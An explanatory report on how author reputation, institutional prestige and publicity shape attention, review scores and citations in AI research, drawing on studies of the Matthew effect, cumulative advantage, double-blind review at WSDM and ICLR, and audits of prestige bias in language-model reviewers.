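# How Reputation, Money and Publicity Affect Which AI Research Is Noticed and Credited

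## How attention and credit are shared out in AI research

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) share their work mainly through papers, and they now write far more of them than anyone can read. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the yearly meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the main conferences on language technology, received 692 long papers in 2015 and 4,407 in 2024. Reading a technical paper properly can take a day, so people have to decide what to look at before they know what is in it. They rely on signals they can check in seconds, such as an author they have heard of, a famous company, a post from a widely followed account, or a high place on a leaderboard (a public ranking of AI systems by test score).

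These signals affect both attention and credit. Attention means that people read, share, review, report or cite a piece of work. Credit means that they name someone as the source of an idea or result, whether in a citation, a prize, a job offer or conversation. The two usually go together, but not always. A student's paper may find thousands of readers because a famous professor's name is on it, and those readers may then remember the idea as the professor's.

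Well-known AI research groups get a great deal of attention and credit. They also tend to have more computers and staff, and often better ideas, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead comes from these advantages and how much from their reputation.

### One paper from posting to citation

Suppose two doctoral students at a little-known university finish a paper on a new way of training language models. They will usually first post it as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In AI this nearly always means posting it on arXiv, a free server whose moderators check that a submission is on topic but do not judge whether it is right. The paper then appears in a daily list with hundreds of others, where readers see little more than titles and authors' names. Some of these authors work at company laboratories, which are research groups inside AI or technology companies such as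 Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A few are independent researchers, who have no post at a university, company or funded institute and whose names most readers do not recognize.

The students also submit the paper to a conference, where a handful of volunteers review it. Most large AI conferences use double-blind review, which hides the authors' names from reviewers, rather than single-blind review, which shows them. However, a reviewer who has already seen the preprint knows whose work it is, and a famous name can then raise the scores. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops and found that reviewers' reported confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Their explanation is that many newcomers have started reviewing and that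 organisers struggle to match papers with people who know the topic.

How widely the preprint circulates depends largely on curator accounts, which are social media accounts with a large following that regularly share other people's new papers. A post from one of them can bring readers, and perhaps citations. Followings on such platforms are extremely unequal. *Attention inequality in social media* (Zhu and Lerman, 2016) found that the top 20% of Twitter users held more than 96% of all followers and received 93% of the retweets, though its sample is a decade old and covered users in general, not researchers. Journalists may take an interest later. They hear of papers partly through the same accounts and partly from company press offices, which the two students do not have.

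Citations come last, over several years. A citation is both attention and credit, since it shows that someone noticed the paper and names the authors as a source. Citations also count toward the measures institutions use to judge researchers, such as the h-index, which is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 20, 9, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3. Hiring committees look at such numbers, and by the time the students post their next preprint, they are either a little better known or still unknown. People at each stage take cues from the stage before, and citations to one paper affect how much attention the researchers' next preprint gets.

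### The Matthew effect

The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who already have recognition to receive more of it for comparable work. It does not include cases where a famous scientist's paper gets more notice because it is a better paper. The sociologist Robert Merton named the effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little.

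Merton saw the effect mainly in joint papers by authors of unequal fame and in discoveries that several people make independently. One physicist among the laureates recalled working things out early on and watching better-known people get the credit. Later, as a laureate, the physicist was probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton gave weight to such testimony because the laureates had gained from the effect and had no grievance to air. However, interviews with prizewinners cannot show how large the effect is.

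His paper also distinguished between credit and attention, which he called the reward system and the communication system. Another laureate described a dilemma involving both over a student's paper. If the laureate's name was on it, people might notice the paper but would give the student too little of the credit, and if it wasn't, perhaps nobody would read it.

Merton thought that relying on authors' names to decide what to read could be useful. Even in the 1960s, any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a study of psychologists found that they based between 15 and 23 percent of their reading choices on who the author was. It is reasonable to expect good work from a scientist who has often been right. Readers then study that scientist's next paper with special care and so get more out of it, which reinforces their habit. Merton recognised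 this as a self-fulfilling prophecy and knew that it could go wrong. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behaved like this.

He did have numbers from a survey of American physicists, in which Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 among their colleagues and physicists without any award had a score of 17. But the scores covered each physicist's whole body of work, and the laureates had presumably done better work. That could explain the entire gap, or the prize could account for part of it.

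### Cumulative advantage and the urn

Mathematics can help show whether a small early lead can grow into a large one without any difference in merit. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price studied this question using an urn of coloured balls, an old device from probability theory. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

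Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, start with one reader each, and every new reader picks one of them with a probability proportional to the readers it already has. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose A or B. If the first newcomer chooses A, it leads two to one, and the next newcomer chooses it with a probability of two-thirds. After two newcomers, the count is three to one, two to two or one to three, each with a probability of one-third. In general, after n newcomers there are n + 1 possible counts, all equally likely.

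In the long run, A's share of readers is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. It has a one in four chance of ending above 75%, and so does B's, so there is an even chance that one of two identical papers ends up with more than three-quarters of all readers. Once each paper has had hundreds of readers, one more barely changes the shares, and anyone who looks back sees a steady, convincing winner.

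If A starts with three readers and B with one, A's long-run share of readers behaves like the largest of three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. That share is below one-half only when all three numbers are, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Paper B therefore finishes ahead only one time in eight, though it is as good as A and starts just two readers behind.

Luck matters most early on. If both papers begin with ten readers instead of one, the chance that either ends with more than three-quarters of the readers drops below 2%. A name that reliably brings a paper its first dozen readers therefore adds many more than a dozen to its eventual readership.

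Price thought the ordinary urn too harsh for citations, because every success for A lowers the chances of B. He argued that nothing has happened when a paper goes uncited, so he changed the rule to make success raise the chance of more success and failure leave it unchanged. In his simplest case, each paper has its own urn with one red ball and one black. Drawing a red ball counts as a success and adds another red ball, and drawing the black ball ends the paper's run. Out of 1,000 papers, about 500 end with no successes, about 167 with exactly one, and about ten with 99 or more. Although the papers start out identical, the result has the same long, thin tail as real citation counts.

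Price called this cumulative advantage. He kept the first half of Merton's verse, in which those who have much are given more, and dropped the second, in which those who have little lose even that. Both halves seem to apply on social media, since Zhu and Lerman found that users whom few people mention or retweet tend to lose followers. Neither urn model shows that merit is irrelevant to real citations, because a field in which better papers steadily attract more readers can produce the same tail.

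### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Nobody can rerun an AI paper's release to see how it would have done with different first readers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts made this kind of comparison with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by running many versions of the same music market in parallel. The experiment, generally known as Music Lab, had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to a song, rate it and then download it if they liked.

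The researchers assigned participants at random. One group saw only the names of bands and songs. The researchers split the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw each song's download count from earlier participants in their own world only. Every song started with zero downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when nobody could follow anyone else, by its share of downloads in the group without counts.

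They ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order with download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the ranked column produced more inequality than the grid. Outcomes also became harder to predict. The same song took quite different shares of downloads in different worlds, and the differences were larger with the ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

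A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity figures, so that 12,207 participants saw unpopular songs presented as popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Researchers choosing papers are in a very different position from teenagers choosing free songs. They can check a proof or rerun an experiment, and they have professional reasons to find the best method, not merely the best-known one. But judging a paper takes hours, while judging a song takes a few minutes, so researchers have more reason to follow others. Salganik and his colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory than in their experiment, where participants could not talk to each other and there was no marketing or press coverage. The safest finding to apply to research is that when people can see what others have chosen,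 differences in success are larger than differences in quality, and success depends partly on chance.

### Proposals with missing names

Music Lab studied popularity among bands that had no reputation. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) studies reputation, in a setting much closer to AI research. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary body, made up mostly of engineers and computer scientists, that writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft proposal, and an email to a mailing list gives its title, authors and abstract, much as arXiv's daily list does for new papers. Members then discuss the draft on other mailing lists, and the authors revise it until the IETF publishes it or it lapses.

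Between 2000 and 2003, the clerks who typed these announcements sometimes replaced some of the names with "et al" when they were busy, typically in the rush before a meeting, regardless of who the authors were. This gave Simcoe and Waguespack a natural experiment, in which ordinary events change one thing at a time much as an experimenter would. They counted authors as high-status if they had chaired an IETF working group, a position something like a journal editor's. Because drafts from the pre-meeting rush might do worse for other reasons, they measured how much the chance of publication fell when "et al" hid a chair's name and subtracted the fall when it hid somebody else's.

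Among 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative, those with no chair among the authors and no missing names had a 5.5% chance of publication. Having a chair named in the email added 10 percentage points. Leaving the chair's name out of the email removed 6.6 of those points, about two-thirds of the advantage. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the lost share at up to three-quarters. The effect is large for such a small change, since anyone who opened the draft would find the full list of authors on its first page.

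The estimate rests on only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden. The coefficients imply that about five of these were published, compared with about 13 if hiding a chair's name had reduced the chance of publication no more than hiding any other author's name. A few different decisions would therefore change the fraction noticeably. The direction of the effect is more secure, because Simcoe and Waguespack found much the same when they measured status by the number of documents an author had already published. When they included both measures in the analysis, the effect was associated with the publication record rather than the chair's title, which suggests that readers took a name mainly as a sign of past work.

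A second set of 1,326 drafts came from working groups, which had often commissioned them, and the IETF published nearly half. Hiding a chair's name made no difference for these drafts, which people were going to read anyway. Among the individual drafts, members discussed a chair's proposal on more mailing lists when the chair's name was visible. Discussion brings comments, comments lead to revisions, and revised drafts have a better chance of publication. The attention that the name attracted may well have improved the work, so a comparison of the finished documents would credit the chair with a quality that the name had helped to produce.

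### Measuring the inequality

How unequal AI research is can be put as a single number, the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one holder has everything. For n papers in order from least to most cited, with x₁ citations for the first, x₂ for the second and so on, and T citations in all, the formula is

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n·T) − (n + 1)/n

For five papers with 0, 0, 1, 4 and 15 citations, the sum in brackets is 3 + 16 + 75 = 94, the total is 20, and G is 188/100 − 6/5 = 0.68. Without the two uncited papers, G is 0.47. The choice of which papers to count can therefore affect G more than decades of change in a field.

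Lu and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally citations were shared among 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each calendar year, they counted only that year's citations and included every paper, of any age, that received at least one. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, rose to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. The rise began the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Because the source's citation records are incomplete before 2012, the flat period before the rise is only about five years long.

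Their second measure concerns topics. They used a standard score to pick ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words frequent in that abstract and rare in others. They then counted how many papers had each word in their top ten and computed the Gini coefficient of the counts. The coefficient changed little for more than two decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years of 2017. Lu and colleagues call this the concentration of attention, but it measures what authors write about and does not directly measure whose papers people read. Using five or fifteen keywords instead of ten changed the level of the coefficient, but it still rose after 2017.

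Ma and colleagues found no such rise in citation inequality. They collected 60,406 long papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and computed a Gini coefficient of citations for each conference in each year. Most values were between 0.6 and 0.8 throughout the period. At most of the conferences, citations were most evenly spread around 2019 to 2021, in the middle of the boom, and became more concentrated afterwards.

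The levels in the two studies are not comparable because Ma and colleagues included papers without citations and Lu and colleagues excluded them. The trends may still be compatible. Over the same years, AI grew from 40% to over 55% of computer science publications. A widening gap between popular and neglected parts of computer science would raise the coefficient for the whole field, with little change within each conference. Neither study tested this. Both support the conclusion that citations in AI are very unequal. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the most cited of the seven conferences, papers had a mean of 230 citations and a median of 35. The evidence that inequality has recently increased is weaker, and it differs between the whole field and individual conferences.

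### A simulation of reciprocal reviewing

Rules unrelated to fame can also produce inequality. To share the work fairly, several large AI conferences now use reciprocal reviewing, which requires authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues suspected that this rule had a side effect, and built a simulation because the rule is too recent to study in real data.

The simulation contains 100 scientists. Five are prolific and submit about 20 papers each per round, while the other 95 submit about two each. Each scientist has a position on a two-dimensional map of topics, and the five prolific ones start close together. Three reviewers score every paper, marking it down if it is far from their own tastes, and the best-scoring quarter is accepted. After each round, scientists move towards the topics of their own papers, and accepted papers shift them more than rejected ones.

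The model applies the rule by giving each scientist a weight of 1 + ρk when it selects reviewers, where k is the number of papers the scientist has submitted and ρ is the strength of reciprocity. Before any matching by topic, the five prolific scientists hold 5% of the total weight when ρ is 0, about 31% when ρ is 3, and about 34% when ρ is 15, roughly their share of the submissions. As ρ increases, the accepted papers cluster more closely around the tastes of these five scientists, and the variety of research interests shrinks faster.

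The simulated reviewers never see authors' names, so double-blind review would not prevent this. But the modellers built much of the outcome into the simulation. Distance from the reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as heavily as the model's stand-in for low quality. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an existence proof, not a prediction. It shows that the rule can favour prolific authors, but not whether it does so at any actual conference.

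### Why inequality alone does not show unfairness

Very different processes can produce the same Gini coefficient, so even a figure as high as 0.7 is not enough to show that attention was shared out unfairly. If the urn model has a hundred identical papers instead of two, each starting with a single reader, the shares settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 on average, purely by luck. A field in which every reader judged each paper on its merits could also reach 0.5 if a few papers were much more useful than the rest.

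Low inequality isn't a good sign in itself either. Of the seven conferences in Ma and colleagues' data, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence had the most equal spread of citations, mostly because its papers were seldom cited; it had the fewest citations per paper. Fixed numbers of places also create inequality. Merton wrote of the "41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and so left out Descartes, Molière and Proust. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions draws an equally sharp line between papers that may hardly differ.

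To show that credit is shared unfairly, one has to hold the work constant while the name on it changes. The IETF's clerks did that by chance. Citation studies usually cannot, so they have to deal with confounders, which are factors such as quality that raise both publicity and citations and so can make publicity look more effective than it is. The usual remedy is a matched control, a paper chosen because it resembles the studied one in venue, year, topic and the standing of its authors. Matching reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, since two papers can agree on all four points and still differ in quality.

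Even a proven effect of names may be fair if names are a good guide to quality. Simcoe and Waguespack tested this with a method from the economics of discrimination. If the IETF had been lenient with chairs, it would have published some of their weaker proposals, and chairs' published documents should then have received fewer citations than other people's. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' documents more, but that could reflect deference as easily as quality. Patents, whose authors had less reason to defer, cited both groups about equally. Academic articles tended to cite the chairs' documents less in one version of the analysis and showed no clear difference in another. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names had given readers real information about quality. If so, choosing what to read by name is sensible on average, but an unknown engineer's equally good draft would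 still get less attention.

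## What an author's reputation does to a paper's review scores

In the IETF study, engineers paid less attention to a chair's draft when a clerk left the chair's name out of an email. Conference reviewers, by contrast, have to read a paper no matter who wrote it. If names still change their scores, reputation affects how people judge work as well as whether they look at it.

### One set of papers, two groups of reviewers

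The best-known experiment on this question in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. The conference had always shown reviewers the authors' names, and its programme chairs wanted evidence before deciding whether to stop. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe splitting the reviewers at random into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Every paper went to two reviewers from each group, so that all authors were treated alike. The experiment covered 500 papers and ended after reviewers had submitted their scores, before any discussion or decisions.

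Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the scores it got from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names. They then estimated how likely a reviewer who could see the names was to recommend acceptance, given that measure and who wrote the paper. They counted authors as famous if they had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 papers overall, and 57 people met both conditions. The researchers defined top universities as the first 50 in a world ranking for computer science, and top companies as Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook.

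They reported the results as odds multipliers. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of one to three. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review would have about a 35% chance with a famous author or a top university, and 41% with a top company. The multipliers compound in this kind of model, so a famous author at a top company would raise the chance to 53%. Each effect was equivalent to raising a paper's quality by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations.

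These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.05 to 2.5 for famous authors and 1.3 to 3.4 for top companies. WSDM reviewers also bid for the papers they want to review, and those who saw the names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some of the favourable reviews may therefore have come from people who already liked the authors' line of work.

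The measure of quality is rough too. The scores of two reviewers who could not see the names had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers and those two reviewers miss part of the difference, the analysis counts the missed part as an effect of fame. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a later study of reviewing in computer science, notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the WSDM design and methods. Average scores, which can be compared without a measure of quality, were about the same in both groups, so reviewers who saw names were not more generous overall.

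### One manuscript under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided having to measure quality by sending every reviewer the same manuscript. Two members of the team had written it: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither. The team had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so nobody could look it up.

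The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so a name could not influence who agreed to review. Of those who then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. The shares who recommended acceptance or only minor revisions were 10%, 24% and 59%, respectively. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although both were the same for all reviewers.

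Naming Smith in the invitation also made people more likely to agree to review the paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% when the invitation gave no name. Naming Inoua had no clear effect on how many agreed, but those who did were more lenient reviewers. This offset enough of the penalty that Inoua no longer did significantly worse than an anonymous author, though Smith kept an advantage.

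This is strong evidence that a name can change the verdict on identical work, but it comes from one finance paper and one extremely famous economist. Few AI authors have anything like Smith's standing, and an affiliation alone may have much less effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak evidence of bias when 4,147 scientists from six fields, none of them computing, rated abstracts with different countries and universities attached.

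### ICLR hides the names

Much of the evidence on AI papers comes from ICLR, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and has hidden them since 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 submissions and ranked them by their authors' citation counts. After the change, scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and did not change significantly for the rest. No group's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, when names were hidden in both years.

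Well-known authors seem to have lost an advantage, but lesser-known ones did not visibly gain. Acceptance rates also hardly changed, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted without the advantage. The finding depends on the method, since Sun and colleagues found no effect of the change when they fitted a straight line through all levels of prestige. They were also comparing one year with the next, so other differences between the years could have contributed.

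Reviewers disagreed more about the same paper when they couldn't see the authors' names, which suggests that the names had given them a common cue. Their decisions may still have improved. The papers ICLR rejected in 2018 gathered fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, possibly because it was rejecting fewer good papers. Sun and colleagues also suggest that risky new ideas, which often take years to attract citations, may have been rejected more often without a famous name behind them.

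Hiding authors' names works only if reviewers don't already know who wrote the paper. In 2017, authors posted 12% of the papers online after ICLR's decision. In 2018 that rose to 55%, so many authors were apparently willing to wait. The other 45% were already online under their authors' names when ICLR made its decision.

### When a preprint gives the authors away

At ICLR, an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs each paper's reviews and decides whether to accept it. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found no meaningful relation between a university's rank and reviewers' scores. But among papers with the same average score, area chairs favoured those from the ten top-ranked universities by the equivalent of 0.15 extra points. Papers from Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of this effect.

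Tran and colleagues then looked at whether a preprint had been visible on arXiv during the 2020 review. A visible preprint was associated with scores up to 0.67 points higher for papers from CMU, MIT and Cornell. The difference was 0.05 points for the rest of the top ten and 0.08 for everyone else, and neither figure was statistically significant. Reviewers that year could only give a 1, 3, 6 or 8. If one of three reviewers raised a score from 3 to 6, the average went up by a full point, so 0.67 is a considerable advantage.

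Tran and colleagues singled out these three universities after testing all ten separately, so some of the apparent advantage may be due to chance. Papers from Google and DeepMind, by contrast, had no measurable advantage with area chairs, although 26 of the 115 chairs were affiliated with them, and Microsoft's papers did worse than their scores would predict.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), a larger study that does not rely on three universities, supports the general pattern. It examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with borderline scores. At equal scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points otherwise.

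Like Simcoe and Waguespack, Ibrahim and colleagues checked how the papers did later to see whether area chairs had held less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. They found no reliable sign of this in 27 comparisons, using measures such as citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared. But they would have found the same thing if area chairs had used prestige as an accurate guide to quality, which double-blind review is meant to prevent.

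### The OpenReview leak and the test that followed

On 27 November 2025, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview, the website many AI conferences use for peer review. The bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and somebody had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions. According to ICLR, outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair and restored all scores to their values before the discussion began.

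Some people on social media responded that conferences should let everyone see authors' names. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how that would affect authors' scores. They used 18,789 scored submissions to ICLR 2026, rather than the leak itself, and sorted them by when a preprint had appeared. They counted a paper as open in practice if it was on arXiv before reviewing began in October 2025, and as blind if it was still not there when decisions were made in January. They excluded papers posted in between. Of the 13,726 submissions that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

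Zhao and colleagues describe the scores as those after discussion. But ICLR had restored the earlier scores, so these must in effect be the scores reviewers gave before the authors replied. This makes the data cleaner, because the leak cannot have influenced them.

The main measure of reputation is the tier of the author's institution, from 1 to 10. Tier 1 is the top ten universities in a world ranking, and tier 10 is those ranked below 1,000th or not ranked. A language model assigned companies to tiers by the strength of their research, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of tier 1.

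The analysis rests on a simple model. Let π be an author's reputation, π̄ (read "pi-bar") the average reputation of everyone who submits, and γ the number of points that reviewers add for each unit of reputation. Reviewers who don't know the author assume an average one and add γπ̄. Reviewers who do know add γπ. The premium from being visible is the difference:

Δ(π) = γ × (π − π̄)

In this model, open review transfers points from authors with below-average reputations to those with above-average ones, and leaves average authors unaffected. The transfer is an assumption. The data can show only whether the gap between better-known and lesser-known authors is wider when names are visible, not whether one side gains or the other loses.

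Better-known authors may also write better papers, so scores could rise with reputation even under blind review. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how much scores rose per tier in each group and called the difference γ. If the link between reputation and quality is the same in both groups, it cancels out. They calculated γ in three ways, depending on whose institution counted. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the true difference were zero.

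| Whose institution counts | Blind: points per tier | Open: points per tier | Difference (γ) | Difference over nine tiers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Using the average of all authors, the nine steps from tier 10 to tier 1 are worth 0.45 points under blind review (9 × 0.050) and 0.64 points under open review (9 × 0.071). About 70% of the top tier's lead therefore remains even when reviewers have no preprint showing the authors' names. That part presumably comes from better work, greater resources and some correct guesses about who wrote the paper. Visibility could account for the other 30%, or 0.19 points.

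### What 0.19 points can change

ICLR's reviewers gave scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. On a paper with four reviews, one reviewer moving up one step raises the average by 0.5, so 0.19 is a small difference, even between the two ends of the reputation scale. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* gives papers' average scores a mean of 4.21 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so 0.19 is about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effects at WSDM were several times larger, but reviewers there were shown the authors' names, while ICLR reviewers had to come across the preprint to learn them.

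An extra 0.19 points changes the decision only for papers just below the acceptance bar. If scores followed a bell curve with the mean and spread above, and ICLR accepted every paper averaging 5 or more, about 5% of all papers would miss by less than 0.19. Moving from the bottom tier to the top would then raise a typical paper's chance of acceptance by roughly five percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues found the same concentration in the middle of the scale. Among open papers, each step up in the tier of the most prestigious author's institution was associated with a 2.5 percentage point increase in the chance of averaging at least 4.5. The increase was only 0.2 percentage points for averaging at least 2 and 0.3 for at least 7. These figures include any effect of real differences in quality. They also don't show that reviewers rely more on names when they are undecided. If reputation raised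 scores by the same small amount across the scale, the most papers would still cross a threshold in the middle, because that is where the most papers are.

The study's main weakness is that authors choose when to post their preprints. The open papers came from better-ranked universities, with an average rank of 343, compared with 427 for the blind papers. If leading groups tend to post their strongest work early and other groups post more indiscriminately, the slope for open papers would be steeper even without any bias. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound, but it could also be too low. Some reviewers of open papers surely never saw the preprint, and some reviewers of blind papers guessed the authors. Both would make the measured difference smaller than it would be if ICLR printed the names on every submission.

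The result also depends on whose reputation is measured. The first author has usually done most of the work on an AI paper, and for first authors the difference is a third as large and could easily be due to chance. After a standard correction for testing three versions, only the result for the average of all authors would remain statistically significant. When Zhao and colleagues measured reputation by h-index or citation counts instead, most results were in the same direction but weaker. They did not test these results for significance because they could find these figures for only a minority of first authors.

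### Why early posting can look harmless

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion about preprints. They compared 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that authors had posted online before the review deadline with papers that were not yet online, matching each pair on 18 characteristics, including topic, length and the authors' citations. ICLR accepted the early-posted papers about 10 percentage points more often. But these papers also later received roughly twice as many citations, so they were probably better in ways the matching missed.

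To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for the hidden difference in quality. Suppose early-posted papers are accepted 10 percentage points more often than their matches and become highly cited 8 points more often. The method attributes 8 of the 10 points to quality and the other 2 to early posting. Elazar and colleagues tried nine definitions of "highly cited", and the remaining effect was below 4 points in seven of them and not statistically significant in four.

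The correction is valid only if early posting does not itself bring citations. The next section examines whether it does. If it does, the method subtracts too much and understates the effect on acceptance.

A true average of zero would still be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' model, in which the premium averages to zero because some authors gain what others lose. A better test is whether early posting helps prestigious authors more than others, and Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference. Before the correction for quality, early posting was associated with a rise in acceptance of 2.4 points for the top ten institutions and about 12 points for the others, the opposite of what prestige bias would produce. But if a gap of ten points can arise by chance in these data, a real gap of five points would be very hard to detect. The study is good evidence against a large advantage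 for famous institutions but provides little evidence about a small one.

The ACL used to have an anonymity period during which authors could not post a paper they were submitting, partly to stop well-known groups from benefiting from early posting. It abolished the rule in January 2024. Elazar and colleagues, who had questioned the rule's justification, write that they will probably never know whether their paper influenced the decision.

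### AI systems as reviewers

Some reviewers now let a language model write their reviews. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors of AI-written text on more than 75,000 reviews for its 2026 conference and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. A language model can also score the same manuscript many times with only the author changed, whereas a human reviewer would notice the repetition.

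Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on 600 of the ICLR 2026 submissions with five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The prompt either left the author out or described them as a less established researcher, a mid-career researcher, or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the senior description than for the less established one. The difference was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5.

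The average effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because the paper gives it as 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same set-up. Zhao and colleagues regard the test as support for their findings about human reviewers, but the support is weak because the test shows how language models respond to an explicit description of someone's fame. People who happen to recognise a name may respond quite differently.

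University names alone also affect the scores. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine older models 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, changing only one detail about the author at a time. All nine favoured highly ranked universities, though the final scores were usually tied. The preference was stronger in the probabilities the models assigned to possible scores. With one small model, Ministral 8B, the final score favoured the higher-ranked university in 4% of comparisons on accepted papers and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. When the researchers instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, the higher-ranked university scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%.

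*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the largest of these audits and found the smallest effect. It collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, which were attributed to invented authors from Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the little-known universities received quality scores 1.0% lower when the model played an editor and 0.6% lower when it played a reviewer. As a reviewer, the model also recommended rejecting them half a percentage point more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Howell and colleagues would expect a name to matter more for borderline papers, but all ten of these had already passed review at a selective journal and were far from the borderline.

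They also found that deleting the names did not make the papers anonymous. GPT-4o-mini identified the real authors of six of the ten papers, even though it had no internet access and *PNAS* had published them after its training data ended. That data had evidently included earlier versions and press coverage, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized the authors. A preprint can therefore reveal an author to an AI reviewer even if nobody searches for it.

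## Early posting and sharing on X: what they add to citations

Conferences accept or reject a paper within a few months, but other researchers go on deciding for years whether to cite it. Many of them first come across it as a preprint on arXiv or in a post on X, formerly Twitter. Studies have found that promoted computer science papers receive many more citations than similar unpromoted ones. Randomised trials in medicine and biology, which promote papers chosen at random, have mostly found no clear gain in citations. None of those trials included AI papers, so the accuracy of estimates for AI depends on how well the other studies separated the effect of publicity from that of quality.

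### Half a million papers, most of them in physics

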